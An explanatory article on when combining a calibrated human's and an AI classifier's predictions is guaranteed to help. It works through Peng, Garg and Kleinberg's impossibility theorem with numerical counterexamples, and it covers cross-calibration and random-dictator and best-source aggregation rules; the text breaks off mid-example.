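# When combining a human and an AI classifier is guaranteed to help

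## The problem: two predictions, one decision

Doctors choosing whether to operate, judges ruling on bail and loan officers granting credit all act on predictions, and an AI system now often makes its own prediction about the same case. To reach a decision, someone has to combine the two predictions into one. The hope is that the human and the AI err on different cases, so that the combined prediction is right more often than either alone, a result researchers call complementarity or synergy. Whether anyone can guarantee this, or even guarantee that combining will do no harm, depends on the rule used to combine the predictions and on what is known about how they are related.

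In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays and marked on a slider how probable each of several abnormalities was. CheXpert, an image classifier trained on 224,316 chest radiographs, produced its own probabilities from the images alone. The radiologists could sometimes also read the patient's clinical history. An opaque patch may be fluid, pus or blood, for example, and if the patient has no cough, pneumonia becomes less likely and cancer more likely. If a radiologist puts the probability of an abnormality at 0.7 and the classifier puts it at 0.2, the two predictions still have to become a single yes or no in the report.

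### Calibration

The weight a prediction like 0.7 deserves depends on the predictor's track record. A predictor is calibrated if, for every probability p it gives, a fraction p of the cases given that probability turn out positive. The table shows three calibrated predictors for the same 100 patients, 40 of whom have a disease.

| Predictor | Probability given | Patients | Of whom ill | Right after rounding at one half |
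|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 0.4 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Informative | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| | 0.6 | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| | 0.8 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Perfect | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| | 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The first predictor assigns 0.4 to everybody. It is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless, because it gives sick and healthy patients the same probability. The third predictor is also perfectly calibrated, and it is never wrong.

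*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes this range in terms of groups. A calibrated predictor sorts cases into groups and gives every case the share of positives in its group. If everyone is in a single group, the prediction is the base rate. The finest possible grouping gives the best prediction that the available information permits, called the Bayes predictor. If a sick patient and a healthy one can produce identical scans, even the best prediction from that scan alone will lie between 0 and 1.

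People are only roughly calibrated. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) compared 2,662 chest X-ray reports with matching CT reports and found that the reliability of radiologists' certainty phrases varied considerably between conditions and between radiologists. Nalisnick and colleagues add that people are typically poor at stating their confidence, even in fields where they make good decisions. Theorists nevertheless assume that the human is calibrated, to see which difficulties remain when the human's and the AI's probabilities can both be taken at face value.

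### From a probability to an answer

Of the 25 patients at 0.6 in the table, 15 are ill, so answering "ill" for all of them is right 15 times and answering "healthy" is right 10 times. In general, among cases at probability p, "yes" is right for a share p and "no" for a share 1 − p. Rounding at one half picks the answer with the larger share, so it maximises accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly. The predictor is then right for a share max(p, 1 − p) of the cases at each probability p.

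A calibrated agent's accuracy is the mean of max(p, 1 − p) over all cases, the formula used in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024). For the informative predictor, that is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.80, which matches the 80 right answers in the table. Anyone who trusts that a predictor is calibrated can therefore calculate its accuracy from its probabilities, without knowing the outcomes.

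The quantity max(p, 1 − p) also measures confidence, because it is the probability that the predictor assigns to its own answer. If a predictor is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) uses the gap between the two to measure miscalibration for the same 227 radiologists. A gap of zero doesn't guarantee calibration, since overconfidence on some cases can cancel underconfidence on others. Working without AI, these radiologists agreed with a panel of five experts on 90.09% of judgments, averaged over radiologists and patients. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common the findings are. If nine in ten patients are healthy, a predictor that uses only the base rate is 90% accurate.

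The cut-off at one half also weights false alarms and misses equally. Agarwal and colleagues use a more general rule, in which the decision-maker answers yes when the odds p/(1 − p) exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is four times as harmful, the cut-off falls to 0.2. Accuracy weights the two errors equally and, unlike squared error, doesn't measure how far a probability was from the truth.

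### Common ways of combining

A combination rule takes the two predictions on a case and returns one answer, always the same answer for the same pair. One rule averages the probabilities and rounds. For the radiologist's 0.7 and the classifier's 0.2, the average is 0.45, so the answer is no. Another rule follows the more confident prediction, meaning the one further from 0.5. Here that is the classifier's, so the answer is again no.

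With two predictors, averaging the predictions and following the more confident one always lead to the same decision, because the average falls on the more confident predictor's side. The two rules can disagree only with three or more predictors. For example, if the predicted probabilities of yes are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, the most confident prediction points to yes, but the average is below 0.5 and points to no. Majority voting also needs a third voter to break ties.

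One can also follow the same party on every case. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) considers two further rules for yes-or-no judgments. The first returns yes only if both parties say yes, which reduces false alarms and suits rare conditions. The second returns yes if either party says yes, which reduces misses and suits common conditions. The first rule gives no on the example pair, and the second gives yes.

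Deferral assigns each case to either the human or the AI to decide alone. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a simple rule that takes the AI's answer when its confidence reaches a threshold and the human's otherwise. They chose the threshold by trying values in steps of 0.01 on cases with known outcomes, so the rule involved some learning. According to Nalisnick and colleagues, a case should ideally go to the human whenever the human's chance of being right on it exceeds the model's best possible chance. Estimating the human's chance usually requires information from the case itself, beyond the two predictions.

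In the most common arrangement, the human sees the AI's output and then decides, using judgment rather than a fixed rule to combine it with their own prediction.

### Three benchmarks

Whether a combination looks good depends on what it is compared with. In the ten invented cases below, both predictors are calibrated. The human gives five patients a 0.8 probability of illness, and four of them are ill. The human gives the other five 0.2, and one is ill. The AI gives five patients 0.6, of whom three are ill, and the other five 0.4, of whom two are ill.

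| Case | Ill? | Human | AI | Human's answer | AI's answer | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.8 | 0.6 | right | right | right |
| 2 | yes | 0.8 | 0.6 | right | right | right |
| 3 | yes | 0.8 | 0.4 | right | wrong | right |
| 4 | yes | 0.8 | 0.4 | right | wrong | right |
| 5 | yes | 0.2 | 0.6 | wrong | right | right |
| 6 | no | 0.8 | 0.6 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 7 | no | 0.2 | 0.6 | right | wrong | right |
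| 8 | no | 0.2 | 0.4 | right | right | right |
| 9 | no | 0.2 | 0.4 | right | right | right |
| 10 | no | 0.2 | 0.4 | right | right | right |
| Right in all | | | | 8 | 6 | 9 |

The worse individual scores 6, which is a very low bar for a combination. If the combination scores less than 6, using either party alone would have been better. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it never scores below the worse individual in any setting. Always following the same party is trivially reliable, because that party cannot score below the worse of the two.

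The better individual scores 8, and this is the bar for complementarity. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) adopts a definition that requires the combination to have a strictly lower loss than both the human and the AI on the same cases. An organisation can match this bar, but not beat it, by always following the better party, if it knows who that is. The bar is also purely relative, so, as Ferrario and colleagues point out, an unskilled human and an inaccurate AI can achieve complementarity by performing somewhat less badly together than either does alone.

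An imaginary chooser who picks the better prediction on every case scores 9, the case-by-case best. No combination rule can match this score. Cases 5 and 7 have the same pair of predictions, 0.2 from the human and 0.6 from the AI, but the patient in case 5 is ill and the patient in case 7 is not. The chooser picks the AI's prediction for case 5 and the human's for case 7. A combination rule must return the same answer for both, so it gets exactly one right. Case 6 likewise has the same pair of predictions as cases 1 and 2. Across the four pairs that occur, no combination rule scores more than 8, so complementarity is impossible here even though the case-by-case best is higher.

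The gap can be much wider in real data. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) put 3,957 questions, not all of them yes-or-no, to committees of three human raters and to Anthropic's model Sonnet. The committees were right on 62.5% and Sonnet on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all the questions, the committees were right and Sonnet was wrong, so the case-by-case best was 78.0%. Shi and colleagues call that 12.7% an opportunity. It is the most that choosing between the two answers could add to Sonnet's score, but it doesn't alone show how much of that gain a workable rule could achieve.

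Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, would nonetheless use the case-by-case best as the standard where single errors matter, as in diagnosis or triage. In one of his examples, the human and the AI each have an average loss of 2 and their combination has an average loss of 1, but on every case one of the two predictions has a loss of 0. The usual definition counts this as complementarity, although a better prediction was available each time. The objection is fair, but for yes-or-no answers the stricter standard leaves almost no room for improvement. Whenever the two answers differ, one of them is right, so a combination can beat the case-by-case best only by contradicting the human and the AI where they agree. The better individual is a more useful standard for deciding whether to combine them at all.

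### A guarantee and a good result

Scores like these describe one set of cases, once the outcomes are known. Ferrario and colleagues stress that nobody can observe complementarity at the moment of decision, and a success in one setting may not carry over to another. Campagner and colleagues examined seven clinical studies in which clinicians judged a case, saw an AI's advice and then made a final decision. In three of the seven, the final decisions did better than both the clinicians alone and the AI. In a study of spinal X-rays, the final decisions were 88% accurate, compared with 79% for the clinicians alone and 78% for the AI. In a study of knee scans, they were 77% accurate, below the AI's 80%.

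Averages can hide the same unevenness within a single study. When Shi and colleagues showed their raters three candidate answers from the model, the committees' overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But it rose by more than 30 percentage points on one dataset and fell by 26.3 on another.

Peng and colleagues define a setting as a population of cases with their outcomes, together with calibrated predictors for that population. A guarantee over all settings means that the rule meets the standard in every possible setting, so a single counterexample refutes the guarantee, however well the rule does elsewhere.

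A small change to the ten cases can reverse which rule for combining the predictions is better. In the original table, returning yes if either party does scores 8, and returning yes only if both do scores 6. If we swap the AI's probabilities on cases 3 and 5, and also those on cases 6 and 8, the either-party rule scores 6 and the both-parties rule scores 8. Both predictors are still calibrated, the human still scores 8 and the AI 6, and the case-by-case best is still 9. A hospital that had tested the two rules on the first population would have picked the wrong one for the second, and it could not have detected the problem from the separate records of the human and the AI. The swap changes the joint distribution, which is how often each pair of predictions occurs and how often the patient is ill when it does.

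A guarantee that a combination rule will succeed in every setting is useful because it holds before anyone has collected outcomes, even in a hospital that has never studied how its doctors' errors correlate with its software's. It is also a strict demand, since many possible settings will never arise in a clinic, and a rule without a guarantee can still do well in most of those that do. Weaker guarantees cover only settings that meet some condition, such as the two parties erring independently. Peng and colleagues' impossibility theorem concerns the strictest form, which assumes only that both parties are calibrated and requires the combination never to do worse than the less accurate of the two.

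## No fixed rule is safe with calibrated predictions alone

Almost every rule for combining two calibrated agents, whether human or AI, performs worse than both of them in some setting. Apart from a narrow exception for predictions of exactly 0 or 1, the only rules that avoid this follow the same agent on every case.

### The theorem

The theorem holds for any number of calibrated agents and for every deterministic rule that turns their probabilities into a yes or no. With more than two agents, a reliable rule is one that is never less accurate than the least accurate agent. The theorem does not restrict how common positives are, how accurate the agents are or how their errors overlap.

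Peng and colleagues proved that every reliable rule has one agent, k, whom it follows whenever all n predictions lie strictly between 0 and 1. Following k means returning yes if k's probability is above one half and no if it is below. If k's probability is exactly one half, the rule may return either answer, but it must return the same one whatever the other agents predict.

The agent k must be the same for every pair of predictions. A rule is unreliable if it follows the human on some pairs and contradicts the human on others, and does the same with the AI. This excludes averaging, following the more confident agent, majority voting, the either-party rule, the both-parties rule and any other rule of this kind. For each of these rules, there is a setting in which it is less accurate than every agent, so none is guaranteed to match even the worst agent, let alone the best.

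Two statements in the paper are wrong, though neither affects the result. The paper defines accuracy as the expected value of |Ŷ − Y|, where Ŷ is the answer and Y the outcome, but this is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus it. The formula used afterwards, the mean of max(p, 1 − p), is correct. The paper also restates the theorem with "if and only if", but only the "only if" half is true. For example, a rule that follows the human whenever both predictions are strictly between 0 and 1, but returns no when both agents are certain of yes, satisfies the paper's condition and is wrong every time both are certain of yes.

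### Thirty-four cases

The table shows a population of 34 equally likely cases. The second half repeats the first with the human and the AI swapped.

| Cases | Outcome | Human | AI | Average | Human right | AI right | Averaging right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | negative | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 12 | positive | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | positive | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
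| 3 | negative | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | positive | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | positive | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 34 | | | | | 29 | 29 | 28 |

Both agents are calibrated. The human predicts 0.8 for 15 cases, of which 12 are positive (12/15 = 0.8). The human also predicts 0.4 for five cases, of which two are positive, and 1 for 14 cases, all of which are positive. The AI has the same counts because the two halves mirror each other.

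Each agent is right on 29 of the 34 cases. Averaging is right on 28. Every average in the table is above one half, so the rule returns yes in every case and gets all six negatives wrong. Following the more confident agent gives the same answers, and so does the either-party rule. On each of the six negatives, only the less confident agent was right.

A hospital that discovered this pattern might switch to the both-parties rule, which returns no when the predictions are 0.8 and 0.4. That rule is right on 30 of these 34 cases, but it fails on a different set of 22. In the first 11, four positives have predictions of 0.8 from the human and 0.4 from the AI, one negative has 0.8 and 0, and six negatives have 0 and 0.4. The other 11 are the same with the agents swapped. Both agents are again calibrated, and each is right on 17 cases. The both-parties rule is right on only 14, while averaging is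 right on all 22.

So when the human gives 0.8 and the AI 0.4, the outcome is always negative in the first population and always positive in the second. Both agents are perfectly calibrated in both populations. A rule that receives only the two numbers must give the same answer for this pair in both populations, so that answer is always wrong in one of them.

### Why calibration is not enough

A calibrated prediction matches the share of positives on average across all the cases that receive it, but not necessarily within smaller groups of them. In the table, the human predicts 0.8 for 15 cases, of which 80% are positive. The AI's predictions split those cases into three that it puts at 0.4, none of them positive, and 12 that it puts at 1, all positive. The human's 0.8 is therefore correct for the 15 cases together but far from the actual rate in each group. The cases that the AI puts at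 0.4 split in the same way when grouped by the human's prediction.

*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) defines the stronger property precisely. One forecast is cross-calibrated with respect to another if its probabilities stay correct when we group the cases by both forecasts. If the human gives h and the AI gives a, the human's forecast is calibrated when Pr(yes | h) = h, and cross-calibrated with respect to the AI's when Pr(yes | h, a) = h.

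When a calibrated human and a calibrated AI give different probabilities to the same case, at most one of those probabilities can be correct for the cases that receive that pair. Calibration alone doesn't show which, if either, is correct, because it only requires each agent's errors to balance out across different pairs. If the human's forecast is also cross-calibrated with respect to the AI's, it already contains everything the AI's number could add, so the best rule is to follow the human, and combining the two brings no complementarity.

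Checking for cross-calibration takes a lot of data. Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, simulated a test that Feinberg and Stewart had proposed in 2008. The test divides the probability scale into intervals. Strähl and Ziegel used five, which gives 25 combinations for two forecasters. A forecaster passes if, in every combination that occurs, the share of positives falls inside the interval that forecaster named. Strähl and Ziegel gave one forecaster the true probability of every event and the other only part of the information, so the first should pass. It passed in 11% of the simulated runs with 10,000 events, 33% with 100,000 and 85% with a million.

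Most of the failures come from rare combinations, where a handful of events can put the observed share outside the interval by chance, and the test doesn't correct for this. The test is also stricter than necessary for combining predictions, which only requires knowing whether most cases with a given pair are positive. For common pairs, a modest record of outcomes could be enough to determine that, but some record is necessary, and the rules in the theorem don't use one.

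Combining the predictions can lose information even when the record exists. Nalisnick and colleagues studied the best possible combination of a model's full probabilities with a human's yes-or-no answer. They showed that the result stays calibrated for the groups into which the model sorts cases, but generally not for the human's groups, because the answer alone doesn't show which group the human put a case in. For example, a doctor who puts the probability at 0.55 and one who puts it at 0.95 may both answer yes.

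### The proof

To prove the theorem, Peng and colleagues take any rule that doesn't always follow the same agent and build a population on which it scores below every agent. The agents must be calibrated, which can be done by dividing the cases into groups and predicting, for each case, the share of positives in its group. So to specify a setting, they need only list the cases with their outcomes and state which cases each agent cannot tell apart.

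Suppose that on some list of predictions p₁, …, pₙ, all strictly between 0 and 1, the rule returns yes although agent k's prediction pₖ is below one half. Suppose also that the population contains n + 1 kinds of case, numbered from 0 to n. Cases of kind 0 are negative and all others are positive. Agent i cannot tell kind 0 from kind i, but recognises every other kind and predicts its label with certainty. For each case of kind 0 there are pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) cases of kind i.

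These proportions make the share of positives in agent i's mixed group exactly pᵢ, since [pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)] / [1 + pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)] = pᵢ. On a case of kind 0, agent 1 therefore predicts p₁, agent 2 predicts p₂, and so on. The rule returns yes on this list of predictions, so it gets the case wrong.

The agents do at least as well:

- An agent with pᵢ of one half or more answers yes on its mixed group. It is wrong on kind 0 and right on everything else. The rule is also wrong on kind 0, so it cannot be ahead of this agent.
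- An agent with pᵢ below one half answers no on its mixed group. It is right on kind 0 and wrong on kind i. Because pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) is then less than 1, kind i is rarer than kind 0, so the agent makes fewer errors than the rule.

Agent k belongs to the second group, so k is strictly more accurate than the rule, and no agent is less accurate than the rule. If the rule returns "no" where agent k would say "yes", the same construction works with all outcomes reversed and with (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ in place of pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ).

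If the human predicts 0.8 and the AI predicts 0.4, the ratios are 4 and 2/3. With three negatives, there are then 12 positives that only the human confuses with them and two that only the AI does. These are the first 17 cases in the table. The AI classifies 15 of them correctly, while the human and the averaging rule each classify 14 correctly. The 22-case population comes from the reversed construction.

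One such population shows only that the rule can be less accurate than agent k, since the other agents may tie with the rule. But a rule that doesn't always follow the same agent must disagree with each agent on some predictions, which may differ from agent to agent. Peng and colleagues therefore build one population for each agent and pool them in equal proportions. The agents remain calibrated, because if 80% of the cases an agent scores at 0.8 are positive in each population, 80% are positive in the pool. Accuracy in the pool is the average of the accuracies in the separate populations. The rule is never more accurate than any agent in any population, and for each agent there is one population where the rule is strictly less accurate, so in the pool it is less accurate than every agent.

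So far, the proof doesn't restrict what the rule does when agent k's prediction is exactly one half. Even a sensible-looking rule that follows the human and lets the AI break such ties is unreliable, as an example with 25 cases shows.

The human gives 0.6 to each of the first 15 cases, nine of which are positive. The AI gives 0.8 to ten of them, including eight positives, and 0.2 to the other five, including one positive. The rule follows the human here, so both get nine right, while the AI gets 12. In the remaining ten cases, the human is certain and right about eight: four positives to which the AI gives 0.8 and four negatives to which it gives 0.2. The last two are one positive and one negative, and the human gives both 0.5. The human gets one of them right with any fixed answer at 0.5. The AI gives the positive 0.2 and the negative 0.8, so the rule, which uses the AI to break ties, gets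 both wrong. Over all 25 cases, the AI gets 20 right, the human 18 and the rule 17.

The general argument has the same two parts. In one population, every other agent performs better than k, and the rule performs only as well as k. In a second, the rule breaks ties so badly that it performs worse than k. If the two populations are combined and the first makes up most of the mixture, the rule performs worse than every agent.

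### When one agent is certain

The construction fails if an agent is certain and the rule follows its prediction. A calibrated agent that gives probability 1 is never wrong when it does so, so no population can contain a negative case with that prediction. In the construction, the ratio p/(1 − p) has no finite value at p = 1.

This leaves room for a small amount of collaboration. The human can decide every case except those where the AI's probability is exactly 0 or 1, which the AI decides. This rule is always right in those cases and matches the human in all others, so it is at least as accurate as the human in every setting. Sometimes it is more accurate than both agents. On the 34 cases, it gets 31 right, two more than either agent, because the AI is certain about two positives to which the human gives a probability of 0.4. The roles can also be reversed, so that the AI decides and the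 human corrects its obvious mistakes. Peng and colleagues compare this arrangement to the "robot referees" that make line calls in tennis and offside calls in soccer.

Requiring the AI to be highly confident is not enough to make a rule safe. Suppose the AI overrides the human whenever it is at least 95% confident in its answer. The 81 cases below come from the same construction, with one block for a disagreement with the human and another for a disagreement with the AI.

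| Cases | Outcome | Human | AI | Rule follows | Human right | AI right | Rule right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | negative | 0.4 | 0.95 | AI | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | positive | 0.4 | 1 | AI | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 57 | positive | 1 | 0.95 | AI | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| 6 | negative | 0.6 | 0.4 | human | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 9 | positive | 0.6 | 1 | AI | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | positive | 1 | 0.4 | human | 4 | 0 | 4 |
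| 81 | | | | | 73 | 74 | 72 |

The AI is right on 57 of the 60 cases to which it assigns a probability of 0.95, as calibration requires. On those 57, the human is already certain of the same answer, so the override changes nothing. It changes the answer only on the other three, where the AI is wrong. A higher threshold doesn't help, because the same construction works at 0.99 with 297 positives in place of 57.

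The maximum harm shrinks as the threshold rises. When a calibrated AI is at least 95% confident, it is wrong in at most 5% of cases, so the override can lower accuracy by at most five percentage points compared with the human alone. At 99%, the maximum loss is one point. A manager might reasonably accept that risk, especially if the human is known to make many mistakes when the AI is confident, but the rule still isn't reliable in the theorem's sense.

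### Certainty in real predictors

The exception probably covers very few real decisions. Most classifiers calculate their probabilities with a formula that approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them, so a displayed "100%" may be 0.996 after rounding. Language models can write that they are 100% sure, but according to Shi and colleagues' work on cross-calibration, it is well documented that the probabilities these models state are systematically too extreme or too mild. People are only roughly calibrated, so their stated certainty is no more reliable.

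A record of success cannot establish certainty either. If an AI has been right in all 300 cases where it claimed certainty, its true error rate on such cases could still be 1%, because an AI with that error rate would get 300 in a row right about one time in 20. Whether a 1% error rate is good enough depends on how often the human errs on the same cases, and finding out requires comparing both agents' predictions with actual outcomes. In the sports examples, a ball-tracking system improves on a line judge if it makes fewer mistakes on the calls it takes over, even if it isn't infallible.

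Data can justify a looser version of the override in a particular population. In an experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that the best policy let the AI decide the cases on which it was confident and gave the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction was only negligibly better than dividing the cases alone. The policy relies on measurements of the people and the AI in that experiment, so it is compatible with the theorem.

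Counterexamples also exist without predictions of exactly 1, which appear in every table above but which real predictors may almost never make. If chance reverses each outcome in the same 34 cases with probability 0.05, calibrated agents must give 0.77 instead of 0.8, 0.41 instead of 0.4, and 0.95 instead of 1. All the averages remain above one half, so averaging still returns yes for every case. Each agent is expected to be right on 27.8 of the 34 cases, and the rule on 26.9.

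### Two older impossibility theorems

The phrase "no free lunch" in the paper's title comes from Wolpert and Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). They studied search algorithms, which look for the best value of an unknown function by trying one point after another. Averaged over all possible functions, any two of these algorithms perform equally well, so one that climbs towards higher values is no better at finding the maximum than one that descends.

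The theorem about combination rules shows that each rule outside a small class performs worse than every agent in at least one setting, though the rule may do well in nearly all others. Unlike Wolpert and Macready's theorem, it doesn't average over settings or imply that all rules are equally good. It also ranks rules by their worst case, since always following the human is reliable and averaging is not. Wolpert and Macready pointed out that their own theorem allows two algorithms to differ in their worst case.

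The two results have the same lesson for practice. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes that the uniform average over problems is a tool and that nobody should read the theorems as advocating it. How well an algorithm works depends on how well it fits the problems that actually occur. Wolpert adds that knowing real problems aren't uniformly distributed doesn't by itself show which algorithm to use. Similarly, the 34 cases are artificial, but that doesn't make averaging the human and AI predictions safe in a hospital. To establish that, someone has to describe the populations that occur there and show that averaging works on them.

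Peng and colleagues also mention a resemblance to Arrow's theorem on voting, in which the only remaining procedure is a dictatorship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists four conditions: a procedure must handle any preferences individuals might have, respect unanimous preferences, compare two options using only people's preferences between those two, and not always agree with one individual's strict preferences. No procedure meets all four except in the simplest cases. The first condition resembles the demand that a combination rule work in every setting, and in both theorems one individual ends up in control.

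Arrow's theorem, though, is about voters ranking options, where there is no fact about which ranking is right. It also needs three or more options (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Arrow impossibility theorem*), whereas a yes-or-no classification has two. Combining predictions is hard because an answer can be false, and the probabilities alone don't show which agent is more likely to be right when they disagree. Arrow's dictator also settles only the comparisons on which the dictator has a strict preference, whereas a reliable combination rule cannot let the other agents decide even when the chosen agent's probability is exactly one half, unless one of those others is certain.

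### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers only fixed functions of the predictions, so it doesn't apply to a rule that also uses the case itself, such as the X-ray. Such a rule might distinguish the three negatives in the table from the 12 positives that the human also rates 0.8. Access to the image doesn't guarantee this, because the rule also has to use the right features, and finding those normally requires data on outcomes.

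A doctor who looks at the scan again after seeing the AI's output is outside the theorem for the same reason. Peng and colleagues still suggest that the theorem helps explain why people so often fail to benefit from an AI's predictions. Even an unbiased person would usually not know how the AI's errors relate to their own. This explanation is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it, because people can draw on much more than two numbers.

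The theorem as stated also doesn't cover a rule that is given the base rate, because the rule could then use a different function for each base rate. But a rule given the base rate, and nothing else about the population, must still follow one agent. In the 34-case population, 28 cases are positive. If we add 22 negatives to which both agents give probability 0, exactly half of the 56 cases are positive. The agents now score 51 each and averaging scores 50. The same method works for any base rate strictly between 0 and 1. Both agents are always right on the added cases, so a rule that scored below them before still does.

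Data on outcomes are far more useful than predictions alone. Someone who knew the joint distribution of predictions and outcomes in the 34-case population could be right every time by answering no when the predictions are 0.8 and 0.4, in either order, and yes otherwise. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) proves a similar result for predictions of a numerical quantity. If the joint distribution is known, the AI's signal helps whenever it isn't redundant. Without that knowledge, a guarantee requires conditions on how the errors correlate.

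Peng and colleagues note that averaging is reliable when performance is measured by squared error instead of accuracy, and that their proof doesn't obviously extend to questions with more than two possible answers. The result also assumes a deterministic rule. A rule that tosses a fair coin to decide which of two agents to follow has an expected accuracy midway between theirs, so on average it is at least as accurate as the worse one.

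## What can be promised when each agent's quality is known

Always following the human is reliable, but it does worse than following the AI whenever the AI is more accurate. No fixed rule, even a randomized one, can match the better agent in every setting. The table shows two populations in which both agents are calibrated.

| Population | Cases | Positive | Human | AI | Human right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
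| A | 5 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 4 |
| A | 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 8 | 8 |
| A, total | 15 | 6 | | | 9 | 12 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 40 | 36 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 36 | 36 |
| B, total | 50 | 40 | | | 42 | 40 |

In population A, the human knows only the base rate and the AI knows more. In population B, the AI knows only the base rate and the human knows more. In both populations, there are cases where the human predicts 0.4 and the AI predicts 0.8. A rule must answer yes to this pair to match the AI in population A, where four of the five such cases are positive. It must answer no to match the human in population B, where six of the ten are negative.

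Randomizing the answer doesn't remove the conflict. If a rule answers yes to this pair with probability q and gives the best answers elsewhere, its expected accuracy is 0.2(1 − q) below the AI's in population A and 0.04q below the human's in population B. No value of q eliminates both gaps, because A requires q = 1 and B requires q = 0. The best compromise for these two populations is q = 5/6, which leaves a gap of about 3.3 percentage points in each.

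We can't tell which population a single pair of predictions came from, but we can tell from a batch, because a calibrated agent's average confidence equals its accuracy. In population A, average confidence is 60% for the human and 80% for the AI. If the agents aren't calibrated, we can use a record of their past accuracy instead. Once we know which agent is better, we can easily match its accuracy, but it is harder to say whether we can guarantee more than that.

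### Choosing an agent at random

Someone who doesn't know which agent is better can toss a fair coin for each case to decide whom to follow. Peng and colleagues' theorem doesn't exclude this, because it covers only deterministic rules. The expected accuracy is midway between the two agents' accuracies, regardless of how their errors are correlated. That is 10.5 right out of 15 in population A and 41 out of 50 in population B. Random choice therefore never achieves complementarity.

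Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2023), in *A Random Dictator Is All You Need*, studied this rule for groups of equally good agents who each recommend yes or no. The decision-maker knows how common positives are and how often an agent says yes to positives and to negatives, but not how the recommendations are correlated. Answering yes with a probability equal to the share of yes votes is equivalent to following an agent chosen at random.

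No rule has a better worst case than following a randomly chosen agent. Suppose each agent is right 75% of the time. A randomly chosen agent is then right 75% of the time, however the agents' recommendations are correlated. If all the agents always make the same recommendation, there is in effect only one agent, and no rule can beat 75%.

Arieli and colleagues also judged rules by their regret, which is how far a rule's accuracy falls below that of an ideal decision-maker who knows the correlation. Let a be the share of negatives to which an agent says yes, and b the share of positives to which it says yes. Random choice also has the smallest maximum regret if the number of agents is at least 1/a and at least 1/(1 − b). Two useful agents can never meet this condition, because a would have to be at least one half and b at most one half, but a useful agent has b above a.

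For one human and one AI, the two criteria can therefore favour different rules. Suppose that 50 of 100 cases are positive, and that each agent classifies 60% of the positives and 10% of the negatives as positive. Each agent is then right on 75 cases. Many populations fit this description, including C and D.

| | Population C | Population D |
|---|---|---|
| Positives: both say yes | 10 | 30 |
| Positives: one says yes | 40 | 0 |
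| Positives: neither says yes | 0 | 20 |
| Negatives: both say yes | 5 | 0 |
| Negatives: one says yes | 0 | 10 |
| Negatives: neither says yes | 45 | 40 |
| Right: random choice | 75 | 75 |
| Right: yes with probability 0.8 if they disagree | 87 | 72 |
| Right: ideal decision-maker | 95 | 80 |

Arieli and colleagues derive a formula for two agents, which gives the rule with the smallest maximum regret. For these agents, that rule answers yes 80% of the time when they disagree. It is never more than 8 points behind the ideal decision-maker, while random choice is 20 points behind in population C. But in population D the rule gets 72 cases right, fewer than either agent alone. Someone who has to promise a minimum would therefore choose at random rather than use this rule, which suits someone who wants to avoid missed opportunities.

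In large groups, majority voting can do far worse than random choice. Suppose each agent is right slightly more than half the time. In nearly all positive cases, slightly fewer than half of the agents might say yes, while in the few remaining positive cases they all do. If the negative cases mirror this pattern, each agent keeps the same accuracy, but the majority is wrong almost every time.

### Following the best source

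When the agents differ in quality and the decision-maker knows which is better, following the better one beats a coin toss. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2026) call this the best-source strategy. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, they proved that no other strategy has a better worst case for a yes-or-no decision about a yes-or-no fact.

In De Oliveira and colleagues' model, the decision-maker knows how often each source of information produces each signal when the fact is true and when it is false. The decision-maker also knows how common each possibility is, but not how the sources are correlated. They score a strategy by its average payoff under the least favourable correlation, and call a strategy robustly optimal if no other has a higher score.

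In their example, a health agency is writing a guideline for patients, half of whom have Covid and half of whom have flu. A treatment is worth 30 to a Covid patient and −20 to a flu patient, and no treatment is worth 0. One study found that 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients cough. Another found that 50% of Covid patients and 90% of flu patients have a fever. Nobody has studied the two symptoms together.

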